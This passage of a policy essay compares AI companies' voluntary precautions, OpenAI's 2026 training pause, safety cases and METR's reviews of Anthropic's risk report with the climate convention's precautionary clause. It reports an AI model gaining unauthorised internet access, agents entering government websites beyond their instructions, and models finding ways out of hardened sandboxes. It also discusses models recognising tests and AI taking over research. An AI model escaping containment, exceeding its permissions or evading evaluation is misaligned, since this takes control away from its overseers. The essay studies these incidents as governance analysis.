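### Incidents and unproved threats

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were partly responses to events that had already happened. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, attributes the slowdown to an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and to early evidence about Astra.

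Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then restored each kind of work under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The largest planned run remained on hold. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

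OpenAI went further, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it did so after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the company had disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

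OpenAI's decision was part prevention, which deals with known risks, and part precaution. Blocking the route to the internet was ordinary prevention, because the access had already happened. Stopping the rest of its most advanced training was closer to precaution, because nobody had shown that those runs would lead to an escape or that an escape would cause serious harm.

The incident probably explains when OpenAI paused training. Researchers had warned for years that models might get around their developers' controls, and OpenAI had continued training. It stopped after a model did so, even though the access was limited. OpenAI still acted before a disaster, but the two decisions of 2025 are stronger evidence than the September pause that a company will act on an unproved threat alone.

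### Safety cases

On 28 September, while the pause was in force, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power.

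A developer making a safety case for a training run might first claim that the model cannot reach the internet. It would support this with narrower claims, for example that the computers have no live connection and that a monitor will stop the run if one appears. Each narrower claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempted break-ins. A reviewer can then look for the weakest step, which is much harder when a company only says that it takes safety seriously.

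By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. It had moved frontier training offline and built a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the models found new routes to the internet and ways out of hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to isolate a program. People had not found these weaknesses, so the results justified some of the caution.

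A strict requirement for safety cases would resemble strong precaution, since training could not continue until someone had made the argument for safety. OpenAI took a softer position, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepting that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because new abilities emerge as models improve. OpenAI bore the burden of proof, but it also wrote the standard, produced the evidence and judged whether the evidence was good enough.

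### Comparison with Article 3.3

The table compares the two 2025 decisions and the September pause with the climate clause.

| | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Training pause, September 2026 | Article 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Possible help with weapons of mass destruction | Possible help for a novice in causing severe biological harm | A research model's access to the internet | Threat of serious or irreversible damage |
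| Evidence | Better results on proxy tasks, threshold undetermined | Mixed results, no definitive evidence | An observed failure of containment | Less than full certainty, with no stated minimum |
| Action | Filters, monitoring and security | Filters and training to refuse | A halt of 11 days, then stricter containment | Measures recommended, amount left open |
| Cost | Some wrong refusals and more computing | Some wrong refusals | Delayed research and more computing | A consideration to take into account |
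| Who decides | Anthropic | OpenAI's management, with board oversight | OpenAI | Each Party |
| Who can object | Anyone in public, but no outsider could change the decision | The same | The same | Other Parties, with no penalty for the offender |

The companies were more specific than the 1992 negotiators. They named a capability, tested for it and attached particular measures to it, so it is possible to check whether they kept their promises.

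Both companies also chose measures that fit the article's preference for low cost. The filters covered a small range of requests, and the pause lasted 11 days. All of these measures were easy to reverse, which is sensible when the evidence may soon change. But a company has an obvious reason to prefer safeguards that let it keep selling its product, and these decisions do not show whether either company would give up a profitable model if that were the only adequate precaution.

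### METR's review

Outside researchers checked part of Anthropic's reasoning in 2026. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and makes an argument much like a safety case. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company also listed weaknesses in the argument, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

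METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

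The reason for METR's agreement matters more than the agreement itself, because if a model is safe only because it can't yet cause a catastrophe, there is less reassurance with each more capable model. Anthropic would then need evidence about the next model's aims or about the company's ability to control it, and METR found that evidence inadequate.

The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their text, although it did neither. A second team had much better access for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. That section concerns the danger that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had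 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By the reasoning Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, that possibility would be enough to bring in stronger protections.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. The last point is true of any voluntary arrangement. Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar programme with METR and three other organisations. These evaluators can find and publish problems, but they cannot stop a release.

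Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. More access will not solve this problem. An accountant can check a company's books against accepted rules, but METR has no equivalent rules for loss of control, so even a fully independent reviewer would have to rely heavily on judgement.

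### Voluntary precaution and loosened thresholds

Supporters of voluntary precaution can point out that developers have the best information and can act within days. California took a year to replace SB 1047 with a weaker law, while OpenAI introduced extra monitoring for Astra on the day it decided the model might be dangerous. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, praised the 2025 biology decision as an example for other developers. Amodei argues that a leading company can raise industry standards by showing that careful development is possible, and says Anthropic's safeguards have cost it a lot commercially.

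The timing of the two biology decisions partly supports this view, since OpenAI followed Anthropic within two months. But OpenAI's framework already provided for such a step, so the company may have acted for its own reasons.

The main weakness of these safeguards is that a company can change its own rules when they become inconvenient. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee with access to the systems. The company may have had good technical reasons, because insiders are very hard to stop, but the change made the standard easier to meet shortly before the company had to meet it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from the same month, pointed out that such frameworks were voluntary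 and that the United States had no binding rules on frontier AI.

Anthropic made a larger change to its safety policy in 2026. When it released Claude Opus 4, the policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Critics quoted by Mowshowitz say the third version abandoned the commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In August Anthropic maintained that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

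Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This exception is understandable given the competition, but it lets the least cautious developer weaken the others' promises.

The safeguards AI companies have promised are much more specific than Article 3.3, but the companies can change them on their own. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval. Article 3.3 is harder to loosen because the Parties to the climate convention would have to adopt an amendment by consensus or, failing that, by a three-quarters majority, and three-quarters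 of the Parties would then have to accept it.
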